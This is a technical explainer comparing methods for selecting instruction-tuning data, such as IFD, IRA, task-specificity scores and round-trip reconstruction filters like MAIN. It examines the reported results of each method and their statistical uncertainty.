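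Before computing IFD, Li and colleagues briefly trained the model on 1,000 varied pairs to give it some experience of following instructions. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD. This filtered model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.7%, against 26.5% for the model trained on all of Alpaca. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and preferred the filtered model's 49 times and the full-data model's 26 times. Models trained on random subsets did worse than the full-data model, and those trained on the lowest-IFD pairs did worst of all. However, the filtered model scored lower than the full-data model on MMLU, a test of knowledge, with 36.5% against 41.7%.

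Some of the advantage may come from longer answers. Han and Huang trained two newer models on the 10% of WizardLM with the highest IFD scores. WizardLM is a dataset in which ChatGPT made the instructions progressively harder. Compared with training on the full dataset, this raised the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 6.0% to 6.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.6% to 5.8% for Mistral-7B, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 12.8% for Llama and from 10.8% to 9.9% for Mistral.

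Han and Huang also tested whether difficult pairs make good examples for a model to learn from. They measured each pair's usefulness by placing it in a prompt as a demonstration and checking how much it reduced the IFD of related pairs. On WizardLM, only 14% of the pairs in the top tenth by IFD were also in the top tenth by usefulness. On a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, the overlap was 10%, no more than expected by chance. The test involved no fine-tuning, but it is evidence against treating difficulty as a direct measure of how much a model can learn from a pair.

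### Using a small model as the filter

Computing IFD with the model to be trained can take hours on a large dataset. *Superfiltering* tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, can replace Llama-2-7B, which is more than 50 times larger, in computing IFD. It compares the two models' IFD rankings on three datasets using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on Alpaca with GPT-4 responses and 0.80 on WizardLM.

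The models' rankings matched less closely on which pairs to keep. Only 24% to 42% of the pairs in GPT-2's top 5% were also in Llama's top 5%. This is well above the 5% expected by chance, but the two filters would still give the developer mostly different training sets.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different selections from Alpaca. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score above 1 means the model trained on the selection did better.

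| How the pairs were chosen | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| IFD from Llama-2-7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

IFD beat random selection whether GPT-2 or Llama computed the scores. GPT-2 scored the dataset in 8 minutes and Llama took 161, but Llama's selections led to better models at all three selection sizes, including when GPT-4 compared the models directly. Selecting with GPT-2 still worked better than selecting by ChatGPT's quality ratings, narrowly at 5% of the data and clearly at 10% and 15%.

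### IRA on data with planted mismatches

Du and colleagues designed IRA for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each organisation has to find its own bad pairs, so the check must take little compute. Scoring with IRA took about 1% as long as training.

Each of their main experiments divided 8,000 pairs from one specialist dataset, on medicine, finance, mathematics or molecular science, among five simulated organisations. The researchers corrupted half of the pairs by swapping responses between them. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in stages on the pairs with the highest IRA, starting with the best matches and rescoring the remaining pairs between stages.

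Since this method changes the order of training as well as the data, IRA selection was also tested with the pairs in random order. The finance column below gives the win rate against a model trained on uncorrupted data, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Training data | Medicine | Mathematics | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted, no selection | 75.0% | 29.9% | – |
| Half corrupted, no selection | 68.1% | 20.5% | 26.6% |
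| Selected by perplexity | 70.3% | 22.4% | 43.7% |
| Selected by IFD | 71.4% | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| Selected by IRA, random order | 72.5% | 25.2% | 69.0% |
| Selected by IRA, best matches first | 75.1% | 29.0% | 72.1% |

On the medical questions, selection accounts for 4.4 points of the 7-point gain and the training order for the other 2.6. When the training order is random, IRA's lead over IFD is small outside finance. The mathematics test has 245 questions, so the difference between 25.2% and 24.4% is two correct answers.

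In a separate check of the pairs each filter kept, IRA selection raised the share of uncorrupted pairs from 50% to 93%, compared with 88% for perplexity and 70% for IFD. Yet the models trained on IFD's selections did better than those trained on perplexity's in all four subjects, so something besides removing mismatches evidently mattered too.

IRA is ideally suited to detecting swapped responses, which break the link between instruction and response but leave each intact. On medical data with other kinds of damage, the full method outperformed the other methods for truncated responses, substituted words, added noise and a mixture of faults. When words were deleted from the responses, it scored 71.0%, behind perplexity at 72.2% and IFD at 71.8%. On real conversations between users and ChatGPT, it scored 4.78 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.60 for IFD selection and 4.48 for training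 on all the data.

### Difficult pairs and mismatched pairs

When an instruction hardly helps to predict a response, the request may be difficult or open-ended, or the response may be wrong for it, and the measurement doesn't distinguish these cases. Selecting by IFD makes most sense when the pairs are already fairly clean and the developer wants a small set without too many easy edits, while IRA makes most sense when many responses may belong to other instructions. The cutoff at 1 doesn't remove all mismatched pairs, since a mismatched instruction can still help a little by indicating the subject or format.

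Results conflict on whether the pairs whose instructions most help predict the response make better training data. Du and colleagues compared training on high-IRA and low-IRA pairs, apparently from uncorrupted data. The high-IRA pairs gave better results in all four subjects, including 25.6% against 17.3% in mathematics. But on Alpaca, the low-IFD pairs, whose instructions also help most, gave the worst results. Differences between the tests may explain part of this conflict. Specialist questions often have one correct answer, whereas the Alpaca test used a judge to compare chat responses, which may favor models trained on stories and explanations.

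Lei and colleagues found that IFD selection did poorly on noisy data. They used about 310,000 synthetic coding pairs, some of which had meaningless requests or responses. They also tried measuring prediction in the other direction, by how much the response helps to predict the instruction:

$$\text{RMI} = \log \text{PPL}(x) - \log \text{PPL}(x \mid y)$$

RMI stands for reverse mutual information. In theory, total pointwise mutual information is the same in both directions, but the model estimates the two directions differently, and dividing by the lengths of different texts also changes the result. The correlation between RMI and IFD was only 0.25.

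A low RMI suggests that the instruction and response don't match, but a very high one can also be a bad sign, because a response may reveal its instruction by repeating it. One request in the data is for code to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", an invented term that the response repeats. The researchers ranked pairs by RMI within groups whose instructions were about equally predictable, then fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on different quarters of the data. HumanEval and MBPP test whether the model's programs work.

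| Pairs used | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| Random quarter | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Highest IFD below 1 | 72.0% | 64.8% |
| Lowest RMI | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| Middle range of RMI | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| Highest RMI | 73.2% | 70.1% |

A middle range of RMI nearly matched the full data, while both extremes did worse. IFD's loss to random selection on HumanEval amounts to only three of 164 problems, but the gap on MBPP is wider. The final version of *QAQ* keeps pairs that a large model ranks much higher on RMI than a small model does, which avoids choosing a range by hand. It scored the same as the middle range on both tests. A round-trip filter goes further than either one-way check by having a model write the missing half of the pair.

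### The Task-Specificity Score

IFD and IRA compare an instruction with no instruction. An instruction can pass that comparison just by naming the subject, even if many other requests about it would fit the response equally well. For example, a short factual answer might fit both "Answer the question" and "Summarize the passage". *Task-Specificity Score* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2026) instead compares the true instruction with plausible alternatives.

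They divide each example into an instruction I, an input X such as a passage, and a response Y. A model reads the input but not the response, and writes K other instructions that a user might give. (If there is no input, it writes alternatives to the original instruction.) The Task-Specificity Score (TSS) is:

$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p(Y \mid I, X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y \mid I_k, X)}$$

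Suppose a response has a probability of 0.08 under its true instruction and of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 under four alternatives. The alternatives average 0.02, so the true instruction makes the response four times as likely, and the TSS is log 4, or about 1.39. If all five instructions gave the same probability, the TSS would be 0. The input is the same for all five instructions, so copying from it doesn't raise a response's score. The score estimates how much information the instruction provides about the response beyond what the input already provides.

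If the alternatives are too far-fetched, almost any true instruction will look specific. The variant TSS++ therefore gathers a larger set of candidates and keeps the hardest, meaning those that make the response most likely. It uses s, the average log-probability per response token, so that length matters less:

$$\text{TSS++} = \log \frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}} + \alpha s$$

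Here, s is the value under the true instruction and each s_j is the value under a hard alternative. The temperature τ controls how sharply the score separates them. The last term, weighted by α, raises the score of responses with low conditional perplexity. Kadasi and colleagues also tried weighted versions of TSS and TSS++, which give high-scoring pairs more influence in training instead of discarding the others.

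They trained three models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters on each of three datasets, and tested each of the nine combinations using 5%, 15%, 45%, 75% and 100% of the data. The main result is the sum of the scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how often each method came first, with the weighted versions included under TSS and TSS++.

| Budget | TSS | TSS++ | Random | Perplexity | IFD |
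|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best result at any budget | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The paper's table for the 15% budget shows IFD ahead in one of the comparisons counted here as wins for random selection, but that entry repeats a score from the 45% budget. The average gain stated in the text is correct only if random selection won that comparison.

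At 5%, the winning method beat random selection by an average of 0.7 points, a small gain for a sum of four benchmark scores. At 15%, the average gain was 1.25 points. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the results inflates these gains. Four of the seven methods were versions of TSS or TSS++, so they would have won about five of the nine comparisons by chance if all methods were equally good. They won eight at 5% and five at 15%. Five of the eight wins at 5% went to weighted versions, which, according to the paper's description of the setup, were trained on the full dataset. If so, those five wins do not show that discarding 95% of the pairs by this score works.

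At larger budgets, the biggest success came from training Llama on 45% of Alpaca, where weighted TSS++ scored 147.3 against 141.2 for random selection, with gains on all four benchmarks. IFD gave the best result for Qwen on Alpaca, also at 45%. For Gemma, a random 75% of the data gave the best result on both Alpaca and Dolly.

At a budget of 100%, perplexity selection discards nothing, so it should match ordinary training on the full dataset. For Llama on Dolly, it scored 3.8 points higher. The choice of pairs cannot explain this difference, which gives a rough idea of the noise and is larger than every gain over random selection at budgets of 5% or 15%. The experiments show that TSS measures something different from IFD, but not yet that it reliably selects better training data.

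### Why these checks count as scores

Papers on data selection often group likelihood checks with quality ratings. Han and Huang list IFD alongside AlpaGasus and DEITA as "quality-based approaches", and Fu and colleagues call IFD a quality metric. The label describes how developers use the scores. They give each pair one number, rank the pairs, and train on those above some threshold. The same training pipeline can use rankings from either IFD or ChatGPT's ratings.

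ChatGPT rates the response against written criteria, whereas IFD, IRA and TSS depend on how the instruction changes the probability of the response.

IRA selection is an ordinary consistency filter because it keeps the pairs that match best. IFD selection uses consistency only to remove pairs whose instructions don't help predict the response at all, and then prefers the weakest matches among the rest. A poor result for IFD is therefore not evidence against keeping well-matched pairs.

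## Filtering by reconstructing the response from its instruction

A round-trip filter can start from a response alone, whereas a likelihood check needs both the instruction and the response. One model infers an instruction from the response, another model answers that instruction, and the developer keeps the pair if the answer is close enough to the original response. This suits web text, which contains many possible responses but no instructions. Yang and colleagues built the filter in *MAIN* this way, and researchers in machine translation and question answering had used similar checks earlier.

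### Earlier filters for translations and questions

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences in two languages, but many pairs collected from the web are not translations of each other. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, set out to find the good pairs in a German-English web collection with about a billion English words. The method trains two translation models on clean data, one in each direction. For a German sentence x and an English sentence y, each model gives a cross-entropy per word, and the two values combine into one score:

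$$|H(y \mid x) - H(x \mid y)| + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(y \mid x) + H(x \mid y)\big)$$

Lower scores are better. The second part is the average of the two cross-entropies, and the first part adds a penalty when they differ. A pair with values of 1.0 and 1.2 scores 1.3. A pair with values of 1.0 and 3.0 scores 4.0, the same as a pair to which both models assign a low probability, with cross-entropies of 4.0 each.

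Junczys-Dowmunt then trained translation systems on different selections from the collection and measured them by BLEU, a score for word overlap with reference translations.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Random web pairs | 14.1 |
| Random web pairs that passed a language check | 23.3 |
| Best-scoring web pairs that passed a language check | 30.2 |
| Best-scoring web pairs, no language check | 12.7 |
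| Clean data from other sources | 29.0 |

The language check removed every pair with a sentence in the wrong language, nearly 70% of the collection. The filtered web data worked better than the clean data with this check, but the filter did worse than random selection without it. Junczys-Dowmunt had expected this, because an untranslated copy of a sentence is easy to predict from the original in both directions. Responses that repeat their instructions cause the same problem in instruction data.

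In question answering, the check compared answers instead of their probabilities. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) used three models in sequence. Given a passage about baseball, the first model picked out "1903" as a possible answer. The second wrote a question for that answer, asking when the Red Sox first went to the World Series. The third read the passage and the question and also answered "1903", so the example stayed in the dataset.

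From 8 million passages, the filter kept 2.4 million examples generated by models trained on one question dataset and 3.2 million by models trained on another. Training first on filtered examples and then on human-written ones gave better results than starting with the same number of unfiltered examples. But when the researchers checked some examples by hand, only 39% of 46 kept examples were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. If those rates held for all the examples, filtering raised the share of correct ones from about a quarter to 39%, but discarded between two fifths and a half of all the correct examples.

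Alberti and colleagues could require an exact match because each answer was a short phrase from the passage. A model asked to reproduce a response of several paragraphs will almost never return it word for word, so a filter for instruction data needs a looser measure of how closely the model's output matches the original response.

### How *MAIN* trains its two models

Yang and colleagues start from 3,200 seed pairs, which come from Open Assistant, and 502,000 passages from Falcon RefinedWeb, a large collection of English web text. The forward model and the reverse model begin as copies of the same base model, Llama-2-7B in the main experiments. They then train on the seed data in rounds, with four steps in each:

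1. The reverse model reads each seed response and writes an instruction for it.
2. The forward model trains on the seed pairs and on the same responses paired with the new instructions.
3. The updated forward model answers each seed instruction.
4. The reverse model trains on the seed pairs and on the same instructions paired with the new answers, learning to predict the instruction from the answer.

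Each training step is a single pass through the data. The idea of alternating comes from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that estimates two unknowns by holding one fixed while updating the other.

The forward model learns to produce human-written responses from model-written instructions, and the reverse model learns to produce human-written instructions from model-written responses. Because each model learns to produce only human-written text, the two should be limited in how far they pick up each other's mistakes. The first round starts weakly, however, because in the published algorithm the reverse model that writes the first set of instructions is still the base model, not yet trained for the task.

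The loss in each training step combines the two sources of data. Let L_syn be the loss on pairs that contain model-written text and L_seed the loss on the original seed pairs:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{syn}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{seed}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L_{\text{syn}}}{L_{\text{syn}} + L_{\text{seed}}}$$

If the forward model's loss is 1.8 with model-written instructions and 1.2 with human-written ones, then α is 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.2) = 0.6, and the combined loss is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.56. Equal weights would give 1.50.

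The rule therefore gives more weight to whichever source the model currently predicts worse. That helps if the model can learn something useful from the harder pairs. But the loss may be high because the model-written instructions don't fit their responses, in which case the rule gives bad data more weight. If L_syn doubled to 3.6, α would rise to 0.75. Such a large gap between the losses is unlikely for the forward model, because both measure the same responses and differ only in the instructions. α should therefore usually stay fairly close to one half.

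Yang and colleagues found that the adaptive rule did better than any fixed weight they tried between 0.3 and 1.0. Among the fixed weights, results generally improved as the weight rose, until very high values made training unstable.

### From 502,000 passages to 16,800 pairs

After the last round, the reverse model writes an instruction for each of the 502,000 web passages, and the forward model answers each instruction. The researchers rank the pairs by a cross-entropy meant to measure how well the forward model reconstructed the original passage. They keep the 16,800 pairs with the lowest values, or 3.3% of the pool, and add the 3,200 seed pairs. The final model trains on these 20,000 pairs.

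Unlike the translation filter, this ranking uses probabilities in only one direction. Scoring the instruction given the passage would add little, because the reverse model generated the instruction from that passage and would assign it a high probability.

The alternating training seems to produce good instructions even before any filtering. In a test with Qwen2.5-14B as the base model, GPT-4 compared instructions that different reverse models wrote for the same 1,000 passages. It preferred the *MAIN* instruction to the Humpback one for 69.3% of the passages and the reverse for 12.1%. The prompt told GPT-4 to judge mainly how well each instruction matched the passage, so the test is not evidence that users would write such instructions.

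### What the filter formula measures

Write y for the web passage, x̂ for the instruction that the reverse model wrote, and ŷ for the forward model's answer. In these symbols, the formula that Yang and colleagues print for the ranking is:

$$-\sum_i \log p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, y)$$

The sum runs over i, but i does not appear in the summed term, so the reader has to guess what the model predicts at each step, and there are at least three possibilities.

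Taken literally, the formula measures the probability of the forward model's answer given both the instruction and the original passage. This would be an odd test, because the forward model was trained to answer instructions without a passage alongside. A bland answer could also score well whatever the passage contained, because bland text is easy to predict.

A more natural interpretation is that the passage is the text to predict, which would make the formula the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the passage given x̂. The forward model's answer would then play no part in the score, and the developer could skip generating it. The filter would be a conditional likelihood check, much like ranking by the perplexity of the response given the instruction. It would share that method's main weakness, which is that it doesn't account for how predictable the passage is on its own. It would differ from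 an ordinary perplexity check only in that one model wrote the instruction and the scoring model was trained alongside it.

The score might also compare the answer and the passage position by position. The forward model would write its answer freely, and the code would look up the probability the model had given at each position to the passage's word there. This would use both texts, as the paper's description implies, but it would be fragile, because an answer that began with "Certainly" and then reproduced the passage perfectly would be misaligned by one word throughout.

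The paper's text is compatible with more than one of these, so it cannot settle which calculation produced the published ranking.

Another problem is that the printed formula favors short passages. It sums the loss over tokens without dividing by their number, whereas Junczys-Dowmunt's formula divides by the number of words. A passage of 60 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 has a total of 120, while one of 400 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 has a total of 400. The shorter passage therefore ranks higher, even though the model predicts the longer one much better. The longer passage would need an average loss below 0.3 to overtake it. When a filter keeps only 3.3% of the pool, ranking by the total could select little besides very short passages. Common training software averages the loss over tokens by default, so the researchers may have divided by length without showing it in the formula.

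Anyone who wants to reproduce the filter without confirming the original calculation can use the likelihood version and divide by length. This version is well defined and takes little compute, but it checks the model-written instruction in only one direction. Comparing the lengths of the kept and discarded passages will show whether the ranking has mainly sorted them by length.

### The number of rounds and the cost

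The final model's win rate was 50.11% when the forward and reverse models had trained for one round, 58.20% after three rounds and 54.52% after twenty. With 805 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the results are independent. The 8-point gain from one round to three is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3.7-point drop between three rounds and twenty could be.

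A real decline after many rounds would not be surprising. Over twenty rounds, each model trains on the same 3,200 seed pairs twenty times. It may memorise them and then write worse instructions for unfamiliar web text.

The 58.20% for three rounds is also the main result for Llama-2-7B. Yang and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of rounds on the same test they used to report the method's success, which tends to make the figure a little too high. A developer can avoid this by choosing the number of rounds on separate prompts.

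They report that their method took 5.3 GPU-hours, against 5.0 for the method they compared it with. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor.) In explaining this figure, they describe the training rounds on the seed data but not the answering of 502,000 instructions. The three rounds train the two models on 38,400 pairs in total, counting repeats, so there are 13 times as many instructions to answer as pairs to train on.

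By a rough estimate, generating the text could take longer than the whole reported total time. If the answers average 300 tokens, the forward model has to write about 150 million tokens, which takes more than eight hours at 5,000 tokens a second. The reverse model also has to write the instructions. The likelihood version avoids most of this work, because a model can score an existing passage far faster than it can write a new one. An earlier version of the paper, which tested only Llama and Mistral models, listed the extra computation and time as a limitation of the method.

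### Good pairs that the filter drops

A round-trip filter depends on the facts the forward model has learned. Suppose the instruction is "When did the Forth Bridge open?" and the passage contains the correct answer, "It opened in 1890". The forward model has wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1882, the year construction began, so it gives "1882" a probability of 0.5 and "1890" a probability of 0.02. Suppose also that each word is one token and that the first three words together add 0.9 to the total loss in either case.

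| Response | Total loss | Average per word |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1890 (correct) | 4.81 | 1.20 |
| It opened in 1882 (wrong) | 1.59 | 0.40 |

The filter would rank the wrong response far above the correct one. In a long passage, one date would hardly change the average. But a local history page full of unfamiliar names, dates and places would change it much more, so the filter is likely to drop the page even if every detail is right. The passages the filter keeps will tend to contain what the forward model already predicts, including its errors.

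Open-ended requests cause a different problem. Suppose a web page contains a good short story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from her brother and burns it during a storm. The reverse model generates the instruction "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", and from that the forward model generates a story about a shipwreck. Both stories answer the request well, but the pair gets a poor score because the stories are so different and the instruction does little to make the original more predictable.

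The pair would score higher if the instruction gave away the plot. The filter therefore favours detailed instructions, and the examples that Yang and colleagues publish are of this kind. For a news report about a shooting, their instruction asks for specific details of the victim, the shooter and the surrounding events, whereas the baseline's asks only for a brief article. Detailed instructions may teach a model to follow requests closely but may also give it less practice at short, loose ones. An instruction that quotes most of the response would score best of all, just as copied sentences did in the translation data. A check for long runs of words shared by the instruction and the response would catch this.

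### Later round-trip filters

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use the same idea but check in other ways whether the model has reconstructed the original text. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) is closest to the question-answering method. A model invents a reasoning problem together with its answer, then solves the problem several times from the question alone. The problem stays in the dataset only if the most common solution matches the original answer. Open-ended tasks have no such answer to match, so a reward model rates several responses to each instruction, and the lowest rating becomes the instruction's score. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) extends two-way training to cases with no seed pairs. Models write answers for existing questions and questions for existing answers, and GPT-4o-mini separately scores each answer's relevance to its question from 0 to 10.

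Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, replace the probability calculation with a judge that reads both texts. They work with web documents on subjects such as history, law and philosophy, where a good answer can take many forms. Their filter has four steps:

1. A model reads a document and writes an instruction that specifies its genre, length, structure and main points, in the voice of an invented persona.
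2. The model answers the instruction without seeing the document.
3. A judge decides whether the answer and the document agree in their core content, and whether the instruction covers the essentials without referring to a source document.
4. The pair stays only if it passes both tests.

The judge can accept an answer that makes the same points in other words, which a ranking by token probabilities would penalise. The wording can differ a lot. Peng and colleagues embedded the documents and the model's answers and found an average similarity of only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the embeddings point in the same direction. Because the instruction summarises the document's main points, the model can also reproduce facts that it didn't already know. But including this summary makes the instructions long and unlike most users' requests.

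For each pair that passes, the model answers the instruction again before training, this time given the document, and the new answer becomes the response. This resembles the rewriting of web text that Nguyen and colleagues tested, except that here a consistency filter comes first.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the data from different stages of the process. The average of eight ability scores was 51.26 before they added the consistency check and 55.22 afterwards, and writing the final answers with the document in view raised it to 57.84. About 60% of the gain that came with the check was in handling long texts, where the score rose from 28.37 to 47.24. The instruction-following score stayed at 38.67.

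The filter alone probably did not produce this gain. The researchers' discussion of different types of answer suggests that the training responses changed at the same stage, from the original documents to the model's own answers. The ablation also lacks a random subset of the same size for comparison. The whole process, including selecting and cleaning the documents, took 2,400 GPU-hours for about 230,000 pairs.

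A round-trip check can also go from the response back to the instruction. *PrivCode++* (2026), a method for generating code from private data, has a strong outside model summarise each program and compares the summary with the original request. This check removed 5.91% of the programs, in addition to the 34.38% that failed a test of whether the code runs.

Comparing instructions instead of responses is fairer to open-ended requests. A model that read the story about the burnt letter would probably infer a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper, which matches the instruction well. But the comparison shows little if a reverse model wrote the original instruction from the response. This check therefore suits existing datasets, while the *MAIN* direction suits web text that has no instructions.

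Neither direction reliably detects false answers, and other consistency checks have the same limitation. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, therefore follow the round trip with two more checks. A model writes up to eight solutions to each problem. For each solution, the same model infers the question and judges whether it matches the original, then checks the facts and logic, and finally checks whether the answer is correct. In the strictest setting, the model repeats every check five times, and any failure rules out the solution.

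Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the accepted solutions raised its scores on two mathematics competitions by an average of 8.4 points. Filtering instead with a single prompt that asked whether each solution was correct, also repeated five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points. Lee and Liang tested the three checks together, so the extra 3.5 points could come from any of them or from having more chances to reject a bad solution. The full procedure needs up to 20 model calls per solution, or as many as 8.5 million calls for eight solutions to each of the 53,125 mathematics questions they started from.

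## Unfiltered, score-filtered and round-trip-filtered data compared

Yang and colleagues tested their round-trip filter, which they call the mutual filter, by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on three sets of 20,000 pairs each. The pairs came from the same web text, and the same reverse model wrote the instructions. They applied no filter to one set, a score-based filter like Humpback's to another, and the round-trip filter to the third. The unfiltered set works as a random baseline, assuming that they drew it at random.

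### The results

| Filter | Win rate | IFEval by prompt, strict | IFEval by prompt, loose | IFEval by instruction, strict | IFEval by instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.40% | 19.41% | 23.11% | 29.74% | 34.17% |
| Score-based | 55.26% | 17.63% | 20.21% | 29.11% | 33.72% |
| Round-trip | 58.20% | 20.22% | 23.36% | 31.17% | 35.37% |

Two of these headings differ from the original table, which appears to have swapped their labels. It labels the 23.11% column "strict by instruction" and the 29.74% column "loose by prompt". With those labels, loose scoring would raise the round-trip Llama model's score by about 11 points by prompt and 12 by instruction. In the paper's main results for Mistral-7B, loose scoring adds only 3.1 and 4.6 points. Swapping the labels back changes the Llama increases to 3.1 and 4.2 points.

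IFEval has 541 prompts containing 834 separate requirements. The arithmetic also suggests that 23.11% is a share of prompts and 29.74% is a share of requirements. A score of 23.11% matches 125 of 541 prompts but no whole number out of 834, while 29.74% matches 248 of 834 requirements but no whole number out of 541.

The round-trip filter comes first in every column and the score-based filter comes last. The four IFEval columns grade the same responses, so the five columns amount to two tests and their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate results would be. If the filters made no difference, the second test would still repeat the order of the first about one time in six. It would do so more often if one of the three models had happened to turn out well in training, since that would help it on both tests.

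Score-based filtering appears more harmful when results are counted by prompt than by individual requirement. Under loose scoring, the share of prompts for which the model met every requirement was 2.9 points lower with score-based filtering than with no filtering, but the share of individual requirements it met was only 0.45 points lower.

### The explanation Yang and colleagues give

Yang and colleagues argue that the score-based filter struggled to find good pairs because the model rating them had been fine-tuned on the seed data rather than trained to score pairs. Nothing in its training rewarded it for recognising whether an instruction and response match. They contrast this with the round-trip filter, which measures the match directly.

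Score filtering may have failed to help in Yang and colleagues' experiment because the rater was too weak to apply its criteria, or because the criteria were wrong. They did not try a stronger rater, which would help distinguish these explanations. If a much better model using the same rating prompt picked pairs that beat the unfiltered set, the rater's weakness would be the more likely cause. If its choices also failed to help, there would be more reason to doubt the criteria. Weakness alone is not an obvious explanation, because Humpback's seed-tuned rater at least doubled the share of good pairs in a small human-labelled test.

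The coarse scoring scale may also have mattered. In Humpback, 41,821 of about 502,000 pairs reached the top cut-off. If a similar number reached it here, the score-based filter had to pick its 16,800 web pairs from a larger group that it could not rank. Cross-entropy gives almost every pair a different value, so the round-trip filter could be as strict as the researchers wanted.

### Whether the gaps could be chance

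A win rate is an average over a limited set of prompts, and another set would give a slightly different figure. If a model wins a share p of n prompts, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{805}} \approx 0.0175$$

The unfiltered model's win rate has a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. The gap between two independent win rates has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points, because both rates are uncertain. The score-based filter's loss of 1.14 points equals about nine of the 805 prompts.

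The models answered the same prompts, however, so their results are not independent. An easy prompt is likely to produce a win for both, and a hard one a loss for both. Such prompts say nothing about which model is better. A paired analysis compares the models prompt by prompt, so that only the prompts with different outcomes matter. If the outcomes differ on a share d of the prompts, and the gap between the win rates is δ, the standard error of the gap is:

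$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

If the results were unrelated, the outcomes would differ on about 49% of the prompts at these win rates (d = 49%), and the standard error would again be 2.5 points. If they differed on 20% of the prompts, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points.

The last column below shows how similar the outcomes would have to be for each gap to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold.

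| Comparison | Gap in win rate | Prompts | Gap in standard errors, unpaired | Outcomes may differ on at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered over score-based | 1.14 points | 9 | 0.5 | 3% of prompts |
| Round-trip over unfiltered | 1.80 points | 14 or 15 | 0.7 | 7% of prompts |
| Round-trip over score-based | 2.94 points | 24 | 1.2 | 18% of prompts |

The published averages don't show how often the outcomes differed. Models trained on mostly different web pairs seem unlikely to agree on 93% of prompts. Even one model's results can vary a good deal when it generates answers with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. The round-trip filter's advantage over the score-based one is the most likely to be real, but it too would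 miss the threshold if the outcomes differed on a fifth of the prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors when comparing models. Anyone with the judge's verdict on each prompt could calculate them for this experiment. Generating several answers to each prompt and averaging the verdicts would reduce the noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), such controlled comparisons could detect differences several times smaller.

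The differences on IFEval are similarly uncertain. With 541 prompts, a strict score near 19% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Compared with no filtering, the score is 0.81 points higher with round-trip filtering (four or five prompts) and 1.78 points lower with score-based filtering (nine or ten prompts). The 2.59-point gap between the two filters is about 1.1 times its unpaired standard error. In a paired analysis, it would pass the significance threshold only if the two models' outcomes differed on fewer than about 10% of the prompts. Counting the 834 requirements separately doesn't solve the problem, because requirements that apply to the same response tend to pass or fail together, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small.

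These calculations account only for the choice of test prompts and treat the three trained models as fixed. Fine-tuning again on the same pairs in a different order would produce slightly different models. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of a 1.8-point gap that variation might explain. Some of the filtered models' IFEval scores don't correspond to a whole number of prompts (17.63% of 541 is 95.4), so they may be averages of several evaluations, but the table gives no measure of spread.

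### The filter and the rest of the method

In its main results, *MAIN* compares the full method with four others, each given 20,000 examples from the same web collection. The four are Humpback; the rewriting method of Nguyen and colleagues; LongForm, in which an existing language model writes the instructions; and Dog Instruct, which edits web responses to read like an AI assistant's. The table gives the best score among these four on each test. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

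| Test | Llama-2-7B, best of four | Llama-2-7B, *MAIN* | Mistral-7B, best of four | Mistral-7B, *MAIN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 52.35% | 58.20% | 45.79% | 48.94% |
| IFEval by prompt, strict | 16.82% | 20.22% | 18.35% | 23.47% |
| ARC | 56.06% | 57.08% | 54.20% | 55.12% |
| MMLU | 45.84% | 45.47% | 50.28% | 52.93% |
| HellaSwag | 80.33% | 81.22% | 79.12% | 79.38% |
| Winogrande | 74.13% | 74.51% | 73.24% | 72.38% |
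| TruthfulQA | 45.77% | 47.40% | 45.98% | 49.76% |

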